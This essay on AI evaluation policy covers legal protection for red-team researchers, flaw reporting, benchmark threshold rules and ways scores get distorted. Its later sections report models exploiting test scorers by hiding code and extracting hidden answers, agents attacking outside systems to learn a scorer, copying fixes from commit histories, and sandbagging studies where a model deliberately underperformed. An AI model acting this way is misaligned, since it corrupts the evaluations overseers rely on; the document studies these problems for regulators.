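Researchers also sought protection from the US government. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including much software. The government considers temporary exemptions every three years. Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one covering research into bias in generative AI, and academic researchers and security groups then asked to extend it to research into other harmful outputs.

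In October 2024, the Register of Copyrights recommended refusing the exemption. Levy reports in *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research* that the Library of Congress accepted the recommendation. The Register agreed that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. But she found that the researchers were held back by companies' ability to close accounts and enforce their terms of service, not by section 1201, and that an exemption would not change this.

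The U.S. Copyright Office also examined the researchers' methods and concluded that section 1201 probably didn't apply to them. Someone who opens a new account after a ban still enters a valid password, and someone who spaces out requests to stay within a usage limit is complying with it. A jailbreak prompt goes through the system like any other prompt, even if it produces an answer the company wanted to prevent. An exemption might even have done harm by implying that similar research without one was illegal.

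The evidence of harm from section 1201 was also thin. Supporters named no specific project that anyone had abandoned because of it, and the artist banned by Midjourney had finished his work using new accounts. This is a fair criticism of the case for an exemption, but researchers may still have reason to fear suspensions, since the artist's experience supports their complaint about them.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another federal agency, supported an exemption. It agreed with most of the legal analysis but thought that using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions could count as circumvention, and a court might agree. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), a Copyright Office official stressed that the refusal was not a judgement on the policy behind the research.

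The Hacking Policy Council, which had campaigned for the exemption, welcomed the reasoning. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that researchers who face threats under section 1201 can now cite the Office's analysis in their defence. They still have no exemption for breaking encryption in research unrelated to security, and the decision does not protect them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

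### Reporting flaws

Researchers willing to take the legal risk still have to work out whom to tell about a flaw. Many jailbreaks work on several companies' models, so telling one company may leave the others exposed. In 2025, Longpre and another group of researchers proposed standard flaw reports, company programmes that accept more than security flaws and protect the people who report them, and a shared system for passing reports to every affected developer.

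In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a system for reporting AI flaws after consulting 49 experts, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A researcher can fill in one form and send it to several developers, security bodies and incident databases. The form has only six required fields, with more questions for certain kinds of flaw.

Their survey of 12 existing reporting systems shows why this might help. One form has seven fields and another has 53. Only three systems let people report anonymously, and only one gives guidance on child sexual abuse material, which it may be a crime for a tester to keep or forward. The main forms at Anthropic and Google take reports of vulnerabilities. OpenAI has two main forms, one for vulnerabilities and one for unsafe content. Google's programme covers three of its four categories of prompt attack and sends complaints about content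 elsewhere. Many of the researchers consulted did not know that the OpenAI and Anthropic channels existed.

A better form makes reporting easier, but it cannot stop a company from suing the reporter or closing their account. The FRONTIER Act would also make reporting easier by letting any member of the public report a critical safety incident confidentially to the Under Secretary, who would have to review developers' reports but not the public's. The Act's definition of an incident covers events such as stolen model weights, loss of control and catastrophic harm. A researcher who found a reliable way to get weapons advice from a model, and told nobody else, would probably have no incident to report.

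The EU's Code of Practice gives some testers much firmer protection. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against the independent evaluators who test their models after release and publish the results. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure policy, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. The main gap is that the company chooses which evaluators get this access, so a researcher whose application it rejects may have no protection.

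American legislators could make a similar promise a condition of a developer's own safe harbour. A developer that seeks protection because its red team found nothing would then have to let outsiders test its system too, and would lose the protection if a court found that it had punished a tester who followed the published rules.

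## Turning benchmark scores into a threshold decision

A benchmark suite produces a list of scores, which someone has to turn into a yes-or-no decision. SB 1047 and the EU's Code of Practice both do this by comparing a new model with a reference model. The strictest rule clears the new model only if it scores below the reference on every benchmark. A regulator can instead combine the scores into a weighted total, called a composite, and compare the totals. It can also use a cheap test of general ability to decide which models need expensive tests for particular hazards. All of these rules misclassify some models, and a drafter can estimate how often before choosing one.

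### How often each rule makes a mistake

In a hypothetical example, a developer compares its new model with a reference model on ten benchmarks, each marked out of 100. The new model's true score is 2 points lower on each. Every measured score has a standard error of 1.5 points, so about two-thirds of repeated measurements would fall within 1.5 points of the true score. A benchmark of 900 questions gives roughly that precision for a model that answers 70% correctly.

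Both models' scores are uncertain, so the standard error of the difference is √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1 points, slightly more than the true gap. The new model therefore scores lower on any one benchmark with probability of about 0.83. If the errors are independent, it scores lower on all ten with probability 0.827¹⁰, or about 0.15, so a developer whose model deserves to pass would fail about 85% of the time.

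A drafter could add a tolerance, so that the new model passes if it scores no more than 2 points above the reference on every benchmark. This raises the weaker model's chance of passing to about 74%. But it also raises the chance for a model exactly as strong as the reference, from about 0.1% under the strict rule to about 15%. Such a model doesn't meet the legal condition, though it isn't necessarily dangerous.

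Averaging the ten scores works better in this example because the errors partly cancel. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is 2.1 ÷ √10, or about 0.7 points. The table compares the rules, first with independent errors and then with errors that shift all ten comparisons equally.

| Rule for passing | 2 points weaker, independent errors | Equally strong, independent errors | 2 points weaker, shared errors | Equally strong, shared errors |
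|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower on all ten | 15% | 0.1% | 83% | 50% |
| No more than 2 points higher on any | 74% | 15% | 97% | 83% |
| Lower on at least eight | 76% | 5% | 83% | 50% |
| Average at least 1 point lower | 93% | 7% | 68% | 32% |

The average has a serious weakness because several low scores can offset one alarming one. A model that is 4 points weaker than the reference on nine benchmarks and 20 points stronger at finding software flaws has an average 1.6 points lower, so it would probably pass. It would also pass the eight-out-of-ten rule. Either of the first two rules would almost certainly stop it.

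A drafter can get most of both benefits by requiring a lower average than the reference and capping how far any single score may exceed it. With a cap of 6 points, a model whose true score is 2 points lower on every benchmark would exceed the cap by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons.

More precise tests would help under any rule. If the developer halved the standard error, the strict rule would clear the weaker model 74% of the time and still clear the equally strong one only 0.1% of the time. But halving the standard error takes about four times as many questions, and good questions are scarce.

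### When the errors are not independent

Errors from the choice of questions are mostly independent across benchmarks, but errors from the harness often aren't. If the time limit is too short for one model, or the model handles the answer format badly, its scores can fall on every benchmark. Ten comparisons then provide little more evidence than one, and adding questions doesn't fix the problem.

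*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) describes a trial for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, that compared 33 models on four benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1 came 31st, although DeepSeek-V3, the model its developer built it from, came fifth. R1 kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues disclose the fault and describe the trial as a proof of concept, but in a real application R1 would have scored low enough to pass under any of the rules in the table.

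Repeating the test with the same settings would have given the same wrong result. A regulator could catch this kind of error by requiring developers to report how many questions the model left unanswered and, if there were many, to rerun the test with a larger limit.

Measurement error in the reference model's score also matters, because it affects every later comparison. If that score is 3 points too high, every new model can score 3 points higher before crossing the threshold. Retesting the reference alongside each new model, in the same harness, would prevent a whole series of models from passing because of one inflated score.

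### The Joint Research Centre's proposal

The EU's AI Act names no benchmark for deciding whether a model matches the most advanced ones, so Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a composite score. They are outside experts, and their report doesn't represent the Commission's position.

They recommend benchmarks that researchers widely accept, that cover varied abilities and that anyone can obtain. As a rough guide, a test should cost no more than $1,000 to run and take one skilled person no more than three days. Their suggested set has six parts:

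- MMLU-Pro, which has questions on many academic subjects with ten possible answers each
- GPQA-diamond, which has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour
- the hardest level of MATH, a set of mathematics problems
- HumanEval, which has short programming tasks
- subsets of SWE-Bench-verified and MLE-Bench, in which the model works as an agent on software and machine-learning tasks.

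The trial used only the first four, so its formula doesn't measure how well a model works as an agent. The proposed SWE-Bench subset would also be imprecise because it has only 50 tasks. If a model completes half of them, its score has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

The weights come from principal component analysis (PCA), a method for summarising many related measurements in a few numbers. The regulator makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. It subtracts the column's average from each score and divides by the column's standard deviation, which puts all the benchmarks on the same scale. PCA then finds the weights that spread the models' totals as widely as possible. Because a model that does well on one test usually does well on the others, this total, called the first principal component, works as a measure of all-round ability. Further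 components describe the remaining differences, such as a model being better at programming than at mathematics.

The first component accounted for 69% of the variation in the trial, and it gave each benchmark nearly the same weight, between 23% and 26%. Converted back to ordinary scores, with 1 meaning 100%, the formula is:

score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25.

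GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier because the models' scores on it were closest together, so a one-point lead there was more unusual.

The regulator sets the threshold by choosing a reference model and calculating its score. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o as an illustration. It scored 73.5% on MMLU-Pro, 43.9% on GPQA-diamond, 47.6% on MATH and 90.2% on HumanEval, which gives a combined score of 0.98 with rounded multipliers and 0.99 with unrounded ones. A model with a combined score of 0.99 or more would count as having high-impact capabilities.

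### How much depends on the reference model

Nine of the 33 models in the trial, including GPT-4o itself, reached GPT-4o's score. By July 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic reference. They had tested a preview version of o1, which scored 2.79, and only two models reached that level. A plain average of the four scores puts the same eight models above GPT-4o as the PCA formula does, so the choice of reference changes the result much more than the exact weights do.

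A companion report, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), found much the same for a different decision, whether a model is general-purpose. It scored 15 models on several mental abilities and combined the scores using three kinds of average, two of which penalise weak areas more heavily. Raising the threshold from 3.5 to 4.0 on the report's scale cut the number of qualifying models from eight to four. At either threshold, switching between the averages did not change the result. The type of average would matter more for specialised models, whose abilities are less even.

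The threshold is a policy choice, which Hobbhahn and colleagues leave to the regulator. PCA can look more objective than it is, because its weights describe how the tested models differ and contain no information about which abilities are dangerous. The weights also change when the regulator adds a model or benchmark to the table, so a model's score can change even if the model hasn't.

Models near the threshold are the hardest to classify. Mistral Large had a composite score of 0.94, just below GPT-4o's. If each benchmark score had a standard error of 1.5 points, the difference between two composites would have a standard error of about 0.11, twice the gap between these models. Mistral Large also beat GPT-4o by 8 points on MATH, so it would pass under a composite rule but not under a rule that requires lower scores on every benchmark. Of the 24 models below GPT-4o on the composite, seven,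 including GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model from the same company, beat it on at least one benchmark.

Hobbhahn and colleagues consider the method robust because the ranking changed little when they altered the data. For example, adding random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points reversed the order of only about 4% of all pairs of models. But most pairs didn't have close scores to begin with. A regulator needs to know how often such errors would make a model near the threshold cross it, which can't be determined from a measure of the whole ranking.

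*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford (Kearns, 2026), makes two deeper criticisms of PCA scores. The first is that the scores ignore measurement error, so they fit the chosen benchmarks too closely and predict results on new ones less well. The second is that they largely track model size. If that holds for the models a regulator cares about, the composite would partly duplicate the computation threshold it is supposed to improve on. Kearns proposes a statistical model that separates size from ability. It predicted results on unfamiliar tests better, but it is harder to explain to a court than a weighted average.

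The method also needs a nearly complete table of scores, and public results have large gaps. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) used a collection of published scores with 76.7% of the entries missing. Statistical methods can estimate the missing scores, but a developer could reasonably object to losing an exemption over scores that nobody had measured. The regulator would do better to run the benchmarks itself on a few dozen models.

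### How close models are to the maximum score

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. Hobbhahn and colleagues would replace a benchmark once the top three models scored within 1 percentage point of the maximum. The regulator could lower that maximum to allow for errors in the answer key.

This rule would probably trigger too late. The top three models on HumanEval in the trial scored 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.9%, so the benchmark wasn't saturated by this definition. But HumanEval has only 164 problems, so chance could plausibly explain any gap between first and third smaller than about 4.5 points. Hobbhahn and colleagues themselves suspected by May 2025 that HumanEval no longer separated the leading models.

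A better rule compares the gap between models with the uncertainty in their scores. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) divides the gap between the best and fifth-best models by its standard error and converts the result, *R*, into an index equal to exp(−*R*²). A gap of half its standard error gives an index of 0.78, and the paper treats 0.7 or above as high saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks examined, 29 reached that level. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. The index can also be high when all the top models do equally badly, so a regulator should check that scores are near the maximum before concluding that the task has become too easy.

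Even in early 2025, the trial's formula left limited room for higher scores. A model with perfect marks on all four tests would score 4.90, and OpenAI's o3-mini already scored 3.11. It had 95.2% on MATH and 97.0% on HumanEval, so those two tests could add less than 0.2 together. Nearly all the remaining room was in GPQA-diamond and MMLU-Pro, so the composite separates stronger models almost entirely by those two tests. Models released since then have almost certainly used up much of that room.

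Replacing HumanEval with the SWE-Bench tasks wouldn't solve the problem. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks that models often fail have faulty tests, which reject correct solutions. OpenAI has stopped using the benchmark. The general method could still work with new benchmarks, but a regulator shouldn't apply the 2025 formula to current models.

Saturation also undermines a rule that lets a new model score slightly higher than a reference model. If the reference model scores above 98% and the law allows a new model to score up to 2 points higher, no model can exceed the limit, however capable it is.

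Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend reviewing the benchmarks, thresholds and instructions every six months. This keeps the test useful but makes scores from different years hard to compare. Burden and colleagues address this by rating the difficulty of each question and recording the difficulty at which a model succeeds half the time. A regulator can then add harder questions without changing the scale. Setting up this scale takes much more work than calculating an average. Their question set has more than 16,000 rated items, and another AI model did most of the rating.

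### A cheap screen followed by costly tests

A regulator can make the decision in stages. Under the tiered version of Hobbhahn and colleagues' proposal, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further testing. The other models are tested on GPQA-diamond and MATH, with illustrative cut-offs of 40% and 45%, and only those that remain are tested on the full set. Nineteen of the 33 models in the trial would have stopped after the first test. DeepSeek-R1 was one of them, so tiered testing is just as vulnerable to a faulty harness as a single round of testing.

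The cut-off in the second step is ambiguous. A model stops there if it scores below 40% "and" 45% respectively, which could mean that it must fall below both cut-offs or only one. A statute would need to specify which, because some models fall below only one. Claude 3 Opus fell below the cut-off on MATH but not on GPQA-diamond, and the largest Llama 3.1 model fell below the cut-off on GPQA-diamond but not on MATH.

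These tiers measure only general ability. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) proposes using such scores as a first stage, followed by tests for particular dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The first stage would also include quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models meant for sensitive uses, such as medical diagnosis, would go on to the second stage regardless of their general ability.

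Screening models with a cheap test first can save a lot of money. In a hypothetical group of 100 models, ten are hazardous, and a full hazard test costs $500,000 per model. The screen sends nine of the hazardous models and 21 harmless ones on to the full test. If the full test detects 90% of the hazardous models it examines, the two stages together catch about eight, compared with nine if all 100 were fully tested. The screen therefore saves $35 million on full tests and misses roughly one more hazardous model. Whether the saving is worth it depends on how much harm a missed model could do. A regulator can miss fewer by lowering the screen's cut-off and paying for more full tests.

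Vanschoren argues that a model can be dangerous without being among the most capable, which is a good reason to test for hazards directly. But his first stage has no quick test for biological or cyberattack skills. A weak general-purpose model with unusual knowledge of pathogens might never reach the second stage unless someone already identified its intended use as sensitive.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the leading companies, closes most of this gap. A developer can skip the costly tests only if its model scores below set thresholds on every general benchmark and below separate thresholds on cheap tests related to each hazard, and if the developer has not specially trained the model on chemical or biological data. The hazard-related tests include questions about laboratory protocols and a search for security flaws in software.

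METR leaves the thresholds blank but suggests setting them well below the scores of the leading models of early 2024 and, on the hazard-related tests, below those of human experts too. The template requires a low score on every benchmark. This strict rule is much easier to defend in a screen than in a final decision, because a harmless model that exceeds one threshold by chance goes on to more testing, which can still establish that it is harmless.

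In the resource-intensive stage, the developer looks for tasks that the model can't do even after serious elicitation. For chemical and biological weapons, one suggested test is an uplift study in which people without expertise attempt harmless substitute tasks. The developer repeats this stage at least every six months, and for any model trained with at least four times as much effective computation as the last one it tested. Effective computation accounts for improvements in training methods.

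### Whether general scores predict hazardous capability

A screen based on general ability works only if hazardous abilities rise with general ability. Ordinary abilities do tend to rise together. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), which the Joint Research Centre's proposal builds on, found that a few components captured most of the variation in scores on standard benchmarks. But those benchmarks covered subjects such as common sense, mathematics and programming, so the finding is only indirect evidence about weapons or hacking.

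The published scores that METR collected give some direct evidence on whether general ability tracks hazardous skill. On MMLU, an older and easier version of MMLU-Pro, OpenAI's o1 scored 91.8% and GPT-4o scored 85.7%. On BioLP-Bench, a test of biological laboratory protocols, o1 scored 33% and GPT-4o scored 20%. The o1 model led on both tests, which is consistent with the assumption behind screening models by their general scores. But its lead was 6 points on the general test and 13 on the biological one, so a small tolerance on general scores could allow a much larger increase in a hazardous skill.

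Another pair of models shows the opposite pattern. On a test of finding security flaws, Claude 3 Opus scored 14.1% and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 13.1%, a difference that may be chance. Yet on Hobbhahn and colleagues' composite, a later version of Sonnet scored 1.78 and Opus scored 0.49. Sonnet's general lead evidently didn't bring a similar lead in finding security flaws.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compared more models and found that the most capable often had lower safety scores. This supports a link, but the scoring method exaggerates it. The capability score included biology research skills, and the safety score fell when a model knew more hazardous biology. Being good at biology would therefore by itself raise a model's capability score and lower its safety score. Half of the safety score also measured refusals rather than ability.

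The same problem limits some of the evidence against a link. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general ability and safety, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It measured how inclined models were to take dangerous actions, so the result is a good reason not to assume a capable model is well behaved, but it doesn't show that weak models lack dangerous abilities.

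A score for one hazard-related measure can't substitute for the others. *FUSE* (2026) ranked twelve models by hazardous knowledge, resistance to misuse and the severity of the harm in their answers. The correlations between these rankings were 0.33 to 0.56, and with so few models none was statistically significant. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared safety benchmarks for AI agents and found a median correlation of 0.22. A composite score would average weakly related measures, so a regulator should set a separate limit for each hazard.

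*Safety, or Just Capability?* also shows why a regulator shouldn't rely on a handful of models. In a group of seven, two of the benchmarks seemed to rank models in opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.64, but among 18 models the correlation was 0.02.

Before adopting a screen, a regulator could check the assumption using the method in *Safetywashing* (2024), which calculates a general-ability score with PCA and correlates it with each safety benchmark across many models. The regulator should use tests of hazardous ability with refusals removed, and look most closely at models just below the proposed cut-off, because a high correlation across all models may show only that very weak models are bad at everything.

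The evidence so far justifies using general scores to decide which ordinary general-purpose models to test first, but not clearing a model on those scores alone. Some harms also depend on how many people use a model rather than on what it can do. Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, give the example of a biased model, which can do widespread damage without being near the frontier. They propose using the number of users as a separate criterion, because no benchmark score would reveal that risk.

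## How benchmark scores get distorted

Composite scores, comparisons with a reference model and cheap screening tests work only if the scores reflect what the models can do. A law that attaches consequences to a score gives developers a reason to change the score without changing the model much. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to collapse when someone uses it for control. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) applies the better-known version of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to AI.

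Goodhart's original point applies closely to legal thresholds. Suppose every model that has scored below 40 on a biology test has been harmless, so a legislature exempts models that score below 40. That pattern formed when developers had no reason to want a score that low. Once the exemption is in place, some developers will aim for a score below 40, and the earlier pattern is no evidence that their models are harmless.

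Contamination, tuning to the test's format, selective reporting, exploiting the scorer, and sandbagging can all distort benchmark scores. They leave different signs and don't all shift the score in the same direction, so an evaluator needs to know which one occurred.

### Contamination

By 2024, several studies had warned about contamination in older benchmarks. The most detailed recent evidence concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from 12 open-source projects. The Joint Research Centre's proposal takes some of its tasks from this set. A model receives a description of a bug and the code from before the bug was fixed, and must write its own fix. Hidden tests then check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works.

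The problems in SWE-bench Verified and their original fixes are public, so a model may have been trained on them. OpenAI reports in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. One task required a parameter that the description never mentioned. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

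OpenAI then tried to get three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to reproduce what they had memorised. For each problem, another model, GPT-5, had 15 turns to draw out details that were not in the task description. An AI judge graded the answers, and in the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. All three models reproduced parts of some original problems or repairs. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini reproduced a repair when given only the task's ID.

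This is strong evidence that each model had seen some of the problems, but it doesn't show how many. OpenAI published examples without a count for each model, and its staff checked by hand only the examples they published. OpenAI also reported that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but not how much more likely. A regulator therefore can't use the audit to correct a model's score.

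### What OpenAI's audits found in the tests themselves

The same audit found faults that push scores down. OpenAI examined the 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that its earlier model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details the description did not give, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description left out, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

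OpenAI chose the 138 problems from frequent failures rather than at random. Tests that reject correct answers cause failures, so the sample will contain many of them. The 59.4% is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI did not review the 362 problems outside the sample in this audit, and those would include most of the tests that wrongly accept bad repairs. OpenAI designed and ran the audit itself and reported no outside check of the results.

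These faults also provide a rough way to detect contamination. If at least 16% of the problems are nearly impossible without inside knowledge, a model that had never seen them would be unlikely to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. A model that scores well above 84% has probably seen some of the answers, or is very good at guessing what the test's writers wanted.

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks are longer and more realistic. OpenAI's contamination check had found fewer and milder cases in it. But OpenAI later audited this benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken, and only those received a closer review.

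In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task several times and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. The other review, in which five engineers looked at each task, found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. The two counts are not fully independent, because the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming their own opinions. The audit also can't show how many broken tasks the filter missed among the other 445. Again, OpenAI reported no outside check.

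The best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but 200 of its 731 tasks are broken. A model that scores 80.3% has passed 587 tasks. Only 531 tasks are sound, so at least 56 of those it passed must be broken. About 30 of the broken tasks had tests too lenient to catch an incomplete repair. Even if the model passed all of these, it must have passed at least 26 others despite unfair tests or a misleading description.

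Good guesses may explain some of these. But The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models had copied fixes from the projects' commit histories, the logs of past changes, instead of solving the tasks. The answers were available during the test, so removing them from the training data would not have prevented the copying.

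### Tuning to the test's format

A model can also learn the style of a test without seeing its questions. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where anyone can type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its new Llama 4 model that did well. The leaderboard's operators later said, in a statement quoted on Willison's blog, that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They then added the version people could download.

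Singh and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of tuning by training a small model three times, with the same amount of training but a different share of Arena conversations each time. They then compared each version with another small model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users. The model won 23.5% of the comparisons when trained on no Arena data, 42.7% with 30% Arena data and 49.9% with 70%. Its general knowledge, as measured by the MMLU test, did not improve, with scores of 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively.

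Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions with an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could gain as much from live human votes. That is a fair objection to applying the figure to the leaderboard, but it is less reassuring for a regulator, whose own benchmark would probably be a fixed set with an automatic grader. Some of the gain may also reflect real improvement, because people do ask models the kinds of question found on the Arena.

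A test's format can change a safety score even without deliberate tuning. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats. A developer could therefore improve its result just by choosing the more favourable format. An evaluator can check for this by rewriting the questions in another format, with the same content, and seeing whether the score changes sharply.

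### Reporting the best of many runs

A developer can also distort a score without changing the model or the test. Suppose it runs a test ten times and the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Each run has a 93.3% chance of scoring less than 1.5 standard errors above the model's true score. The chance that all ten do so is

0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.50.

The best run therefore has an even chance of scoring at least 1.5 standard errors too high. The average is slightly higher, about 1.54 standard errors, because an occasional very lucky run raises it. The table uses the 1.5-point standard error from the earlier example of ten benchmarks.

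| Number of runs | Average excess of the best run, in standard errors | In points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 3.4 |

A developer that wants an exemption can report its lowest run, which understates the model's score by as much as the highest run would overstate it. Suppose a law exempts models that score below 60 and a model's true score is 61. One run has about a 25% chance of falling below 60. With ten runs, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%, so the developer can almost always produce a genuine result that qualifies.

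When a developer reports only its best score, it gains less from repeating a test on the same questions than from testing several versions of a model. Any luck in the choice of questions is the same on every repeat, while some versions really are better than others. The sign of either practice is a reported score that moves back towards the average when someone runs the test again.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

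Singh and colleagues studied about two million votes on Chatbot Arena, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that a few developers could test many unreleased versions in private and publish only the best result. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard. Google tested ten in early 2025. The researchers saw no private tests by academic groups.

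Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose that their experience there prompted the study. To see how much private testing could help, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replies that the gap is ordinary noise because the scores' margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlap.

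Arena is right about the noise, but selective reporting takes advantage of noise by choosing the luckier copy. The 17-point gap, however, exaggerates the average benefit of that choice. If the margins are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and publishing the better of two identical copies would add about 6 points on average.

The two sides also disagree about the effect of larger numbers of tests. Singh and colleagues report the result of their simulation inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena's own simulation found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports Arena's result. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, a score has a standard error of about 6 points on the leaderboard's scale, so the highest score among 50 identical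 models would be about 14 points too high.

*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators, distinguishes choosing a better version from choosing a lucky one. It argues that helping developers find their best version is part of a benchmark's purpose, and that the effect of luck fades as new votes arrive. This is a good defence of a leaderboard that keeps collecting votes, but it would not help a regulator that receives one score from one set of tests, because nothing would correct a lucky result after the developer filed it.

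Arena also denies favouring large companies. It published its policy on private testing in March 2024, accepts versions from any developer when it has capacity, and says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. Singh and colleagues may still be right that some developers did not know they could submit several versions at once.

Part of the dispute over data comes from how each side counts open models. Arena objects to the claim that open-source models make up only 8.8% of the leaderboard, and puts the share of open models at 40.9%. The 8.8% figure excludes models such as Llama, whose weights are public but which the researchers do not count as fully open source. When the researchers include these models, they put the share of votes at 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

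In response to the paper, Arena said it would state explicitly that all developers may test several versions, and mark the models it has retired. If a developer tests more than ten versions in parallel, Arena will also call the published score "provisional" until the model receives 2,000 votes after release. This would reduce the effect of luck, but Arena did not accept the researchers' main recommendation that it publish every score permanently.

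### Exploiting the scorer

A model can also get a high score by attacking the software that scores its work. METR (2026) encountered this problem in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids.

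GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same type of harness. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
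|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model if it could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success treats finding the answer as equivalent to doing the work. Discarding the attempts avoids both problems, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model, so the confidence interval became too wide to be useful.

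METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was probably not far beyond its rivals, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI progress. If a law had set a 50-hour threshold, the model would have been below it under one scoring rule and above it under the other two. A statute that relies on such a test should therefore specify how to score cheating before anyone sees the results.

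The evaluation was also only partly independent, because METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Evaluators can find this kind of cheating by reading the transcripts of successful attempts, especially on tasks that should have been hard for the model. How often a model cheats depends partly on how the instructions are worded, so two laboratories could get different results from the same model. Some cheating is evidence of a dangerous capability. A model that breaks into its test environment has shown skill at finding security flaws, which a score of zero would hide. During testing in July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked outside systems, apparently to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

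### Sandbagging

Unlike most cheating, which inflates a model's scores, sandbagging makes a model look weaker than it is. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) explains that developers use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a model that underperforms could be released with too few. The researchers fine-tuned some models to do worse when tested and gave others misleading but harmless features, then checked whether a second team could tell them apart. They also warn that bad actors could train a model to do poorly on these tests.

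The evidence that models sandbag on their own initiative is weaker. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review of research on deceptive AI, points out that in an early study the researchers told the model to answer dangerous questions wrongly. In another study, researchers gave the model a goal in mathematics research and told it that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half the questions correctly. The model then did worse and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

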